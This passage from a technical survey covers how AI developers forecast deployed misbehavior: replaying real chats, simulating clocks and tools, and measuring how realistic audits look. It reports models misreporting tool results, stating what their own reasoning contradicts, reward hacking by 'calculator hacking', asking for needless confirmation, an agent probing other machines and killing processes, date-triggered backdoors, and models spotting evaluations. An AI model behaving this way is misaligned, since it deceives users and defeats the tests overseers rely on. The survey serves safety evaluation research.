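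Replay also predicts the rate itself. According to OpenAI, the median error was a factor of 1.5, which is the error of a forecast of 15 or 6.7 when the true rate is 10. Across 60 forecasts for three models, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehavior are about a hundred times as common as others in every model. A forecast that repeated the previous model's rates would probably also correlate strongly.

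The researchers had preregistered a prediction that replay would forecast GPT-5.4's rates better than assuming they would match GPT-5.2's, but it did not do so overall. Replay had the smaller error in 11 of the 20 categories but was no better on average (p = 0.66). It had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. When rates change little between models, assuming no change is hard to beat, and replay adds errors of its own. But a no-change forecast can never show that a new model is worse, and finding that out is the main reason to forecast before release.

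The table shows seven of the 20 categories, in flagged replies per 100,000.

| Behavior | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreporting or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Stating as true what its own reasoning says is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
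| Encouraging emotional dependence | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Reinforcing delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs | 3.5 | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Replay predicted the tripling of misreported tool results almost exactly, which a no-change forecast would have missed. It did worse on the two categories closest to the harms in long emotional conversations, forecasting a slight fall in both when both rose. The rise in reinforced delusions is small enough that it could be partly chance, but encouragement of emotional dependence more than doubled.

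How strongly the forecasts support replay also depends on when they were made. OpenAI first registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before its release, and they did not significantly beat either alternative. After the release, the researchers made the replay software more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. These clearly beat Challenging Prompts (p = 0.006). The researchers then found two mistakes in their analysis, and correcting them weakened the result (p = 0.047). Because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes, they don't treat the corrected result as confirmation. Replay's advantage over Challenging Prompts is therefore plausible, but the only forecasts registered before the release don't establish it.

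### The calculator-hacking miss

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web-browsing tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in training without doing what its developers intended. The behavior first appeared in GPT-5.1. When the researchers later simulated that model's release, their audit found it, so replay could have exposed it before release. The evidence is encouraging but limited, since calculator hacking was fairly common and was the only new kind of misbehavior they know of from that period.

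For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found no new kinds of misbehavior. This rules out only kinds that occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 replies, and only if the audit never misses a kind that appears ten times in the sample.

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was also for calculator hacking. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, 21 times as high. Chance can't explain a gap this large, because a sample of 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the actual rate and only three or four at the predicted one. The forecast implied that the behavior would almost disappear, but it became three times as common. The researchers attribute most of the error to differences between the replay software and the live product, not to the use of old conversations.

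If the replay software introduces the same error for every model, a developer can cancel it by comparing simulations of two models. For the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 conversations with both GPT-5.6 Sol, its new flagship model, and GPT-5.5 itself, then reported the difference. It forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about the same amount of disallowed content overall, but 40% more disallowed sexual content (0.07% of replies instead of 0.05%) and about 40% fewer disallowed responses about mental health (0.02% instead of 0.03%).

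Only these two changes were statistically significant, and the test was lenient. It used a threshold of 0.1 without correcting for the number of categories, so up to one in ten unchanged categories could pass by chance. The comparison also cancels only errors that affect both models equally. If one model relies more on a tool that the replay software handles badly, the difference between the simulations will be wrong.

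OpenAI also could not check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the software so much that the forecasts and the later measurements were no longer comparable. The validation of GPT-5.4 therefore remains the best evidence of how well the method works. OpenAI says it will prioritize such checks for future models.

### What one regenerated reply cannot reach

Replay can start from message 999 of a real chat, but the old model wrote every earlier reply. In the earlier example of ten agreements in a row, the new model was less agreeable, so old histories would make it look worse than it is. If the two models' rates of agreement are swapped, replay samples the dangerous states that follow ten agreements about one-twelfth as often as the new model would reach them. Replay would still show that the new model is more agreeable in any one reply, but it would miss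 most of the harm that depends on a long run of agreement.

The obvious remedy is to let the conversation continue for several turns. OpenAI's researchers tried this in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. They published no figures and did not say how they produced the user's later messages. Continuing a chat requires a simulated user, whose errors may offset any gain from the extra turns. The result also concerns average rates over ordinary ChatGPT traffic. A failure that builds up over hundreds of messages could be missing from both one-turn and five-turn simulations, so the experiments are weak evidence about long conversations.

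A regenerated turn includes much more of the candidate's own behavior when the candidate is an agent, but the agent also needs files and services to act on. In a separate test on coding agents, the researchers had another model simulate the results of commands.

Users may also behave differently with a new model. They might give a more capable model harder tasks, trust it with more personal matters, or use a tool that wasn't available in the old conversations. Replay can show how the new model responds to past prompts, but not how users' prompts will change. The models in the study had similar capabilities, and each came out within months of the last. The researchers warn that their results provide little evidence about a release that greatly expands what a model can do.

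Finally, replay can find only failures that occur in the sample. OpenAI puts the limit of its experiments at about one failure in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million. The researchers suggest oversampling the conversations most likely to go wrong and correcting for it, as importance sampling does, but they leave this to future work. Oversampling wouldn't help with a failure that no old conversation can trigger. The researchers recommend that developers continue to use adversarial tests for such risks.

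### What privacy filtering removes

Replay needs private conversations, and OpenAI limited which ones it used. The study included only ChatGPT users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. It left out:

- temporary chats, a ChatGPT mode for conversations the user doesn't want to keep;
- conversations by OpenAI employees and by ChatGPT Enterprise customers;
- requests through the API, and sessions with the coding agent Codex;
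- conversations with file attachments, which the software couldn't process.

These exclusions may matter most for the conversations this kind of testing is meant to cover. Someone ashamed of what they are telling a chatbot might well use a temporary chat or opt out of data sharing. Long professional projects often involve attachments, and much long agent work happens in Codex or through the API. No published figure shows how much the excluded conversations differ from the rest, so these biases are only plausible.

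The check after release can't detect them, because it uses the same filter. Suppose that the excluded conversations make up 30% of use and fail five times as often as the others. If the included ones fail 10 times per 100,000 replies, the rate for the whole product is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 50 = 22 per 100,000.

A forecast of 10 would still look perfect, because the later measurement would also be 10. Graders create the same problem. A grader that misses half of all cases of deception will miss them both before and after release, so the two rates will still agree. The validation shows that replay can predict the failure rate the graders will measure on this part of ChatGPT's traffic. How closely that matches the true rate depends on the filter and the graders.

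Before using the conversations, OpenAI also automatically removed account identifiers and information that could identify people. This protects users but slightly changes the text, so the candidate model doesn't read exactly what the old model read. The difference probably matters little in an ordinary chat, but it could matter more in one where the assistant has called someone by name for months, or where relatives' names make clear who did what.

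### Replaying public conversations

Outside testers can't sample ChatGPT's records, but they can replay conversations that people have agreed to publish. WildChat contains about a million such conversations from 2023 and 2024, collected by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who consented. The researchers regenerated the final reply in 100,000 of them with each of three GPT-5-series models and compared the results with the rates in ChatGPT after the models were released.

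Forecasts from WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent ChatGPT conversations. WildChat forecasts of which of two models would misbehave more were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A tester can therefore use WildChat to estimate roughly which failures are common, but it is a weak guide to whether a particular model has improved.

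Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and found that 95% of the forecasts fell within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. That is a wide range for a developer deciding whether a failure happens to ten users a day or a hundred. But replaying WildChat with GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in actual use. This is a good sign for outside audits, because the old replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which weren't known for that behavior, so they couldn't have suggested it.

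Outsiders usually can't see a model's reasoning either, and some kinds of misbehavior are hard to judge without it. For example, a grader that sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior only from 3.6 to 4.0, but about tripled the error for concealed uncertainty.

Forecasts from WildChat are much less accurate in the categories most closely connected to agents, such as misreporting tool results or claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in six such categories were about 37 times as large as in the others. That figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 for misaligned behavior, since the six make up most of those categories. The direction of the difference is therefore more reliable than its size. The comparison used ChatGPT conversations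 as the standard, and WildChat would probably be an even poorer guide to a coding agent that works for days.

Public conversations also allow comparisons between companies, which can't share private records with one another. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts, and GPT-5.4 judged by its own standard whether each answer was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had published scores from Petri, the tool that simulates risky situations, and the two rankings ordered 53 of the 55 pairs of these models the same way.

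Such close agreement is surprising, since WildChat consists mostly of everyday requests and Petri tests for serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary failures may indicate how a model would behave when the stakes are high, or that Petri's overall score may mostly reflect ordinary failures too. If the second explanation is right, both rankings are less informative about dangerous behavior. The judge might also favor models from its own company. Replacing it with o3 barely changed the ranking, but o3 is also an OpenAI model.

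The main limitation for testing long-run behavior is that the public conversations are short. In Sheahan and Carroll's sample, about 67% had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. An outside tester who replays WildChat therefore mostly tests the first minutes of use. Sheahan and Carroll call for public collections of long conversations that use tools and continue over several sessions, and for developers to check these collections against their private records.

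## Observations of states that depend on time and the outside world

A replayed chat gives the model the same text that an earlier model read. But an agent's next action also depends on what the clock, the files and other people's systems return when it acts, and copying the text doesn't restore their earlier state.

### What a transcript can't reproduce

At least six things are lost when a tester copies only the text:

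- **The date.** "File this quarter's report" refers to one quarter on June 30 and another on July 1.
- **Elapsed time.** An agent looks up a shop's stock and finds three chairs. That figure is probably still right if the customer's next message comes two minutes later, but not if it comes two weeks later.
- **Expiring credentials.** An agent logs in with a token that lasts an hour. A tester who resumes the run the next day gets an error that the original agent never saw.
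- **Scheduled jobs.** On Monday, an agent sets up a script that sends invoices every Friday. A test that stops on Monday night never shows what the script sends.
- **Changed web pages.** An agent quoted an air fare from a page that now lists a different price.
- **Other people and agents.** In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents run six firms on one shared clock, so a rival can act while an agent is still deciding.

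Agents often handle elapsed time badly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) reports that agents' decisions about when to use a tool don't match people's sense of how much time has passed. *ChronoState* (2026) describes two resulting errors, in which agents rely on stale information or repeat tool calls unnecessarily.

In *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026), the agent has a conversation about a planned event and then gets a follow-up question, with a virtual clock set to one day before the event, 30 days after it or 120 days after it. In one version the agent has to look up the date itself, in another the message contains the date, and in a third the agent is also told whether the event has passed. Comparing the versions can separate an agent that never checks the date from one that knows the date but still treats the event as upcoming.

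### False clocks

A tester can observe an agent's third week without waiting by changing the clock. *SCLATE* (2026), a system for testing agents that learn over time, uses a hybrid clock that runs at normal speed while the agent or a background job is busy and skips ahead between events. This avoids a problem with skipping ahead alone, which can advance the time while the agent is still running a tool. A program called libfaketime supplies the simulated time to other programs that read the system clock, so scheduled jobs in Claude Code, for example, run at the right point in the scenario.

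Moving the clock forward changes the time only on the tester's machine. If the tester moves it forward by 30 days, an outside service still accepts a login that should have expired, while the agent's computer may reject a website's valid security certificate because it appears to have expired.

Writing a false date into an agent's notes is less effective than having a tool return a false time. In *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), the agent accepted a tool's false time in all 15 runs, but a false date in a note changed no decision in 30 runs, because an agent that can run commands checks the computer's clock.

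The tester also has to decide how fast time passes while the agent works. In *ARE* (2025), a platform for simulated environments, the clock runs while the agent is thinking, so a slow agent can miss something, but the clock pauses between turns. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark built on that platform, adds scheduled events such as a message from a friend. *One Step, Four Clocks* (2026) lists nine benchmarks for agents that operate software through its screen, including OSWorld and WebArena, in which observations and actions strictly alternate. These benchmarks can't test whether an agent clicks in the wrong place because something moved while it was deciding. Even a long trial may involve little real waiting, as in *CoffeeBench*, where the 90 days pass in simulated time.

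### Recorded responses and simulated tools

A tester can replace outside services with recordings of their responses. Software saves each request and response during a real run, then returns the saved response when an agent sends the same request again. The agent sees a web page as it was on the day of the run and can't change anything real.

Recordings fail when the agent requests something new. If each request independently has a 95% chance of matching a recorded one, the chance that 50 requests all match is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Recordings also don't change in response to the agent's actions. An agent that deletes a customer's record may then receive an old response in which the record still exists.

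A language model can simulate the tools instead by reading the agent's command and writing a plausible response. In *OccuBench* (2026), the simulating model receives a set of rules, a list of tools, the starting state and a description of each part of that state, such as a note that the remaining inventory falls after each booking. It has no separate record of later changes and must infer the current state from its context window, which is a weakness in long runs. *EnvSimBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which models predicted the results of running programs less accurately as the number of interdependent changes grew.

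*From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) gives the simulating model a structured record of the current state, a memory of what the run has already revealed, and examples from real runs. It also tells the model to reproduce the errors the real environment would produce. Realistic errors are hard to write without examples. *MCP-Persona* (2026) compared simulated tools with 50 recorded interactions with Lark, a workplace app, half of which had failed. A simulator working only from documentation returned generic error messages instead of the server's own codes. Simulated tools built from observations of the real ones scored about three times as high on text similarity. Any simulator can still fail if it lacks a particular record, such as one user's ID.

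### OpenAI's four aids

To find the source of forecast errors such as the one for calculator hacking, OpenAI's researchers had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own conversations. Any difference from its real replies then came from the replay environment and not from another model's history. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* estimates that with a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect that most of the mismatch came from a difference in how the replay software generated replies, which they have since fixed, so this result is not mainly evidence about tools.

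Tools are the harder problem for agents. Rebuilding everything an agent once had access to may be impossible, but letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that the test is meant to predict. The researchers studied this with about 120,000 runs of Codex by OpenAI employees. A language model played the tools, with four aids:

| Aid | What it adds | Where it stops helping |
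|---|---|---|
| The original run | The same command gets the same result, and a similar command gets a plausible variation | The new model takes a substantially different path |
| The codebase as it stood at the time | The simulator can run commands on the real files and return the real output | A command needs the network or some other outside state |
| A database of past tool calls | Examples show what a response usually looks like | The agent needs a fact specific to this run |
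| Read-only network access | The simulator can look up what a service contains | The service has changed since the run, or the agent tries to change it |

OpenAI acknowledges the limits of using the original run and the codebase as aids to simulation. The limits of the database and network access follow from how they work. Repeating the original run's errors, such as a temporary loss of connection, is valuable because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehavior. Each aid made simulated runs harder to tell from real ones, as did the aids together, but the sample included only runs for which OpenAI had the complete code. Runs that depended mostly on other systems may be harder to simulate.

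### A long-running model in use

OpenAI's July 2026 account of its long-running model shows why conditions outside the transcript matter. OpenAI reports that better results on evaluations built from the model's incidents led to safer behavior in use, and that training the model to remember instructions kept it aligned through longer rollouts. It gives no rates for either claim.

The blogger thezvi doubts that forgetting was the main cause, and argues that the model's drive to finish the task was overriding its instructions. The account doesn't show which explanation is right, because OpenAI added the training, a monitor that reviews the whole run, and more control for users before restoring access. Fewer incidents afterwards could be due to any of these changes.

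When OpenAI replayed some of the environments with the new safeguards, they missed only incidents that OpenAI judged to be of low severity. Two of these began with a fault in the agent's environment. In one, a previously available resource was missing, and the model started exploring other machines without a good reason. In the other, stuck processes made every command hang, and the model tried to stop every process it had permission to stop. A tester who copied only the conversation into a working environment would have removed the conditions that led to both incidents. The missing resource might also be a side effect of the replay, if it disappeared between the original run and the test, but OpenAI doesn't say whether it did.

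### Failure rates that change from week to week

A product's failure rate can change during a deployment even when the model stays the same. The replay study compared weekly rates of each kind of misbehavior within single ChatGPT deployments with the differences between adjacent deployments. At the median, rates varied more from week to week than from one model to the next, but above the 75th percentile, the differences between models were larger.

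Users' requests may have changed from week to week, but OpenAI also updated the system prompt and made other adjustments, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Chance probably contributes too. The study used about 200,000 GPT-5 conversations from 14 weeks. If the weekly rates come from that sample, each week has about 14,000 conversations, and a failure that occurs in 5 of every 100,000 replies would appear less than once a week on average.

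The researchers drew their conversations from a long period to cover a wider range of use, but they now suggest that using only the most recent ones may give better forecasts. For the same reason, if a tester measures one model in March and its successor in May, part of the difference may come from what changed between those months rather than from the models.

### Behavior that changes with the date

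A model can change its behavior in response to the date alone. Developers or attackers can train this in as a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only after a particular trigger. Price, Panickssery and colleagues studied this in *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024). A tester who never presents the trigger would miss the backdoor, however long the history. If the trigger is news from after the model's training, moving the clock forward may not set it off.

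More recent experiments found that dates affect ordinary models too. Many open models come with a template that inserts the current date before the user's message. In *The Date You Didn't Set*, Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026) changed only this date for six models on four benchmarks. Changing it from one date to another between 2024 and 2026 switched a median of 6.6% of answers between correct and incorrect. Moving it by one day switched 4.3%, about as many as changing how many questions the software processed at once. Total scores barely changed because gains and losses mostly canceled out. None of the eleven evaluation tools they checked fixes the date by default.

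The date's effect on safety tests depends on how the tester chose the prompts. The researchers took 786 jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, that had worked on Llama 3.2 3B with the date set to April 26, 2026. All worked again on that date, but only 68–85% worked on each of eight other plausible dates. Because the researchers had kept only the successes, some decline was likely, as with the selected transcripts of GPT-4o. On a set of harmless requests not selected this way, no plausible date significantly changed how often any of the models refused.

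Implausible dates had larger effects. Only 35–53% of the jailbreaks still worked when the date was 1970 or 2000, which a misconfigured clock might report, or a date chosen to disrupt the model. A tester with a broken simulated clock could therefore conclude that a model is safer than it is.

Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Dating the Model*, tested nine open models on every date in 2024. The gap between a model's best and worst dates reached 14 percentage points on math problems, though comparing the extremes of a whole year overstates the typical difference. They found no date that was consistently better, so a tester can't choose a neutral one. Rewording the system prompt caused about as much variation as changing the date, which suggests that models are sensitive to small changes in general. The main difference is that the date changes without anyone editing the prompt.

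GPT-5.1's scores also varied over one week in December 2025, by up to 4% on a set of difficult science questions. Two runs on the same day always gave identical scores. OpenAI inserts the date on its own servers, so the researchers couldn't hold it fixed, and something else on the servers could have changed between days.

### Clocks that make a test look like a test

A clock that moves only when the agent acts can also reveal that the environment is simulated. Each command in *CoffeeBench* advances the clock by 30 simulated minutes, however long it really takes. In *Trilemma* (2026), a study of agents whose goals conflict, some agents noticed that the clock advanced with each tool call and concluded that the environment was simulated. They didn't necessarily conclude that someone had invented the people or the situation to test them, so *Trilemma* recorded the two beliefs separately.

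A simulation that convinces one model may not convince its successor. In *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, Habdank (2026) put agents in charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat, and corrected details that had revealed that it was a simulation. Grok 4.7 still called the habitat a simulation in its recorded reasoning during the routine opening of 75% of runs, compared with 7% for Grok 4.6 with the same prompt.

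A correct date can also make a model suspicious. According to *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a blog post from November 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro read the true date in its system prompt, took it to be in the future, and treated ordinary editing work as fiction. In *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, from early 2026, the model took the current date as further evidence that it was being tested. Both are users' reports based on the model's visible reasoning, and the second user says the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer anyway. Still, they show that a model may suspect a test during real use. If it does so equally often in a constructed state, its suspicion doesn't make that state less realistic.

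## Statistical comparisons of constructed and deployment states

A tester who has a sample of real late states, such as a few thousand users' chats at message 900, can compare constructed states with them using a two-sample test, without running the model under test. The null hypothesis is that both sets came from the same distribution. The test reduces the difference between the sets to one number and rejects the hypothesis if chance alone would rarely produce a number that large (usually less than 5% of the time). The test's power is its probability of rejecting the hypothesis when the distributions differ.

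The tests used to compare constructed and deployment states assume that the states are independent. A hundred states from each of 50 chats carry much less information than 5,000 states from separate chats, and the same problem affects states forked from a single conversation. Taking one state per user is therefore safer.

### Comparing averages

The simplest method compares one property at a time, such as the length of users' messages. Zhou and colleagues did this in their study of simulated customers. For each behavior, they compared the simulator's rate M with people's rate H using the Dice coefficient,

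100 × 2 min(M, H) / (M + H),

which is 100 when the rates are equal. GPT-4o scores about 7 for short messages (1.0% against people's 29.0%) and about 48 for polite wording (49.0% against 15.3%).

Constructed and real chats can have the same average and still differ greatly. Suppose that in every constructed chat the assistant agrees with the user in half of its replies, at random. In half of the real chats it agrees 95% of the time, and in the other half 5% of the time. The average is 50% in both sets, but the last ten replies are all agreements in about 0.1% of the constructed chats and 30% of the real ones. Some classical tests compare the whole distribution of a property instead of its average, but they work well only for one property at a time. They can miss a difference in how properties combine. For example, long chats and agreeable replies might each be as common in the constructed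 set as in the real one, but never occur together in the constructed set.

### Kernel tests

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares many properties at once. The tester turns each state into an embedding and chooses a kernel, a function that scores the similarity of two embeddings. The Gaussian kernel, for example, gives 1 for identical embeddings and approaches 0 as they get further apart. The squared discrepancy, in the form that *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) gives, is

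MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2 E[k(X, Y)].

Here k is the kernel, E is an average, X and X′ are two independent real states, and Y and Y′ are two independent constructed ones. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 between two real chats, 0.70 between two constructed chats (higher because one tester wrote all the constructed chats), and 0.55 between a real and a constructed chat. MMD² is then 0.60 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.20.

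To find out whether 0.20 is large, the tester can shuffle the labels "real" and "constructed" among the states, recalculate the value, and repeat this a thousand times. *Credal Two-Sample Tests of Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) explains that this permutation test works because the labels are interchangeable if the states all come from one distribution. The tester rejects the null hypothesis if the true labels give a larger value than 95% of the shuffles do.

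With the Gaussian kernel and some others, the exact MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical, but this guarantee covers the embeddings, not the states themselves. If the embedding captures a chat's topic and tone but not whether a summary kept the user's rule, the test can't detect that the constructed summaries always keep it.

### Training a classifier to tell them apart

A classifier can learn for itself which features separate the two sets. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023), a review, credits the idea to the statistician Friedman. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe the usual procedure:

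1. Label the states from one set 0 and those from the other set 1.
2. Shuffle them and set some aside for testing.
3. Train a classifier on the rest to predict the label.
4. Measure its accuracy on the held-out states. If the two sets come from the same distribution, the accuracy should be close to 50%.

The tester can also read the states that the classifier labels most confidently, which may show how constructed states differ from deployment states. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried to distinguish papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning. Their neural-network classifier detected the difference in every trial with 216 held-out papers. Two versions of the MMD test detected it in 91% and 26% of trials.

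### The rare states that a test can miss

Even a perfect classifier can do only as well as the difference between the distributions allows. Total variation distance, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one set of states. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no states in common. If P(c) and Q(c) are the probabilities of state c in deployment and in the constructed set, then

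TV = ½ Σ |P(c) − Q(c)|.

With equal numbers from each set, the best strategy is to assign each state to whichever distribution makes it more likely. This strategy is right with probability ½ Σ max(P(c), Q(c)), so

best accuracy = 1/2 + TV/2.

Suppose that the constructed states match deployment perfectly, except that they omit a kind of state that makes up 1 in 1,000 real ones. TV is then 0.001, and the best possible accuracy is 50.05%. According to Lopez-Paz and Oquab's formula, a test at the 5% significance level has a 50% chance of detecting an accuracy of 1/2 + ε with about

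n = (1.645 / 2ε)²

held-out cases. Here ε is 0.0005, so the test needs about 2.7 million cases. The table gives the numbers for other omissions.

| Share of deployment states omitted | Best possible accuracy | Test cases for 50% power | Test cases for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 55% | 270 | 620 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 27,000 | 62,000 |
| 0.1% | 50.05% | 2.7 million | 6.2 million |
| 0.01% | 50.005% | 270 million | 620 million |

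These numbers apply to tests that compare a classifier's accuracy with a coin flip, which *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) criticizes as underpowered. If the classifier already recognizes the kind of state missing from the constructed set, counting how often that kind appears in each set takes far fewer cases. Among 5,000 real and 5,000 constructed states, the classifier would find about five real examples and no constructed ones. If the kind were equally common in both sets, all five would come from the real set only about 3% of the time, so 10,000 cases give a roughly even chance of detecting the difference.

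However, a tester who could describe the missing kind of state would probably have written some examples of it. A classifier that has to discover the kind would have only about five examples to learn from in every 5,000 real states. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence about rare states, which are often the ones that matter. If the missing kind leads to a harmful reply 20% of the time, it adds 20 harmful replies per 100,000. That is more than the total rate of several kinds of misbehavior that OpenAI measured in ChatGPT, including reinforced delusions.

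Failing to reject the null hypothesis that two distributions are the same doesn't show that they are, because a test with too few cases will almost never detect a difference. In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the distributions differ by at least a margin the tester chooses, so rejecting it is evidence that the difference is smaller. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) develops kernel methods for such tests. However, a margin small enough to rule out the loss of a 1-in-1,000 state requires a very large sample.

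### OpenAI's checks

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* tested whether a discriminator based on GPT-5.4 could tell real agent runs from simulated ones. The discriminator read the shared beginning of a Codex run and two versions of the final turn, one real and one with simulated tools, and had to identify the real one. It wrongly chose the simulated version 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of its four aids, and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

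This shows that the aids removed the clues that this discriminator could use. Eight rounds of alternately improving the prompts for the simulator and the discriminator made the discriminator stronger but also tuned the simulator against it. A classifier trained on thousands of labeled runs might still separate the two. The real turns also came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, a possible clue that the discriminator did not use.

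The researchers measured evaluation awareness in ChatGPT conversations. GPT-5.2 had written the final replies in all three kinds of transcript. The researchers gave complete transcripts to separate copies of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each transcript came from ordinary use or an evaluation. One monitor searched the reasoning behind the replies for statements that the model was being evaluated, and another looked for reasoning about how the model was being overseen, which the paper calls metagaming.

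| Measure | Real use | Replayed conversations | Conventional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector calls it an evaluation | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being evaluated | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The detector mostly relied on obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions. Its false alarms in real use often came from people informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

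The total variation distance (TV) between two sets of transcripts is at least the difference between the rates at which any detector flags them. This lower limit is at least 0.935 for conventional evaluations and real use, so the two barely overlap. For replay and real use, it is 0.0026. With more than 200,000 transcripts of each kind, that difference is about four standard errors, so a strict two-sample test would reject the hypothesis that replay and real use are the same. But the difference is too small to matter much for most purposes.

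The detector can't provide an upper limit on how much replayed and real conversations differ, since there might be differences it doesn't detect. Replay also has an advantage in this test, because everything except the last reply comes from a real conversation. A tester who wrote the whole history shouldn't expect a similar result.

### Splitting the forecast error

The rerun described earlier, in which GPT-5.4 regenerated replies in its own conversations instead of GPT-5.2's, allowed OpenAI to split the error in its replay forecasts into two parts. For each kind of misbehavior,

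forecast rate / actual rate = (forecast rate / rerun rate) × (rerun rate / actual rate).

The first ratio on the right measures the prefix mismatch, which is the effect of starting from another model's conversations. The second measures the environment mismatch between the replay software and the live product.

The largest errors came mostly from environment mismatch. Prefix mismatch alone never caused an error of more than a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator-hacking forecast, which was 21 times too low. The two mismatches can also cancel out. If old conversations double the rate of a failure and the replay software halves it, the forecast looks accurate, but it will be wrong once the developer fixes the software.

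A tester who writes histories can split the error in the same way with a small set of logged real states. The tester first runs the model from these states in the test harness and compares the results with the logged replies, which measures the environment mismatch. The tester then runs the model from the constructed states and compares the two runs, which measures the effect of using constructed states. This effect would probably be larger than in OpenAI's study, where even the mismatched prefixes were real conversations from a few months earlier.

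### Realism win rates

Researchers who build alignment tests have developed similar measures. In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge one test transcript and one real transcript and asked which was the test. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks wrongly. They used it to evaluate audits run with Petri, in which a model called the auditor runs the simulation. Giving the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases raised the win rate substantially.

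In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the auditor draft several versions of each action. A copy of the model under test criticized the drafts, and the auditor revised them. The copy then chose the version that looked most like real use. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took real coding sessions from SWE-chat, cut them off partway through, and had the auditor continue them for up to three exchanges.

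| Study and model under test | Win rate of ordinary audits | Win rate of more realistic audits |
|---|---|---|
| Kissane and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.6% | 32.8% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Ahlqvist and colleagues, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Lim and Neo, three models | 29% | 42% |

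The studies used different judges and different real transcripts, so their rates aren't comparable. A 50% win rate is also not always the right target. Kissane and colleagues compared real transcripts with one another and found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to mistake conversations involving harmful requests for tests. To account for this, Lim and Neo also scored the real sessions they had continued, which won 43% of the time. Their continuations were almost as convincing as the originals, but this comparison used only ten sessions, and much of each transcript was real text.

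Ahlqvist and colleagues used copies of the model under test both to choose the auditor's actions and to judge the finished transcripts, so some of their gains may come from matching what that model rates as realistic. Such gains are still useful, because it matters most whether the model under test can recognize the test. Despite the gains, it usually still could.

Making the parts of a transcript realistic doesn't necessarily make the whole realistic. In *Tools to generate realistic prompts help surprisingly little with Petri audit realism*, a model that imitated real users' messages raised the win rate of the audit's first message from 23% to 47%, but complete transcripts did not improve. The judge still cited the harmful subject and the conversation's overly neat progression. Long constructed chats are likely to have the same problem, where every message might sound natural while the user's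 decline is suspiciously smooth.

The subject of the test can also limit realism. Souly and colleagues compared simulated coding sessions with real ones from the UK AI Security Institute. On ordinary tasks, the best model identified the simulation only 62% of the time, but all the tested models could distinguish sabotage scenarios from real use. They point out that the test would still be representative if a model were just as suspicious of the same situation in real use.

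All these measures depend on small samples of real transcripts. Kissane and colleagues compared each audit with 25 to 30 real transcripts. A sample of 30 has about a 3% chance of including a state that occurs in 1 in 1,000 transcripts.

### Reweighting constructed states

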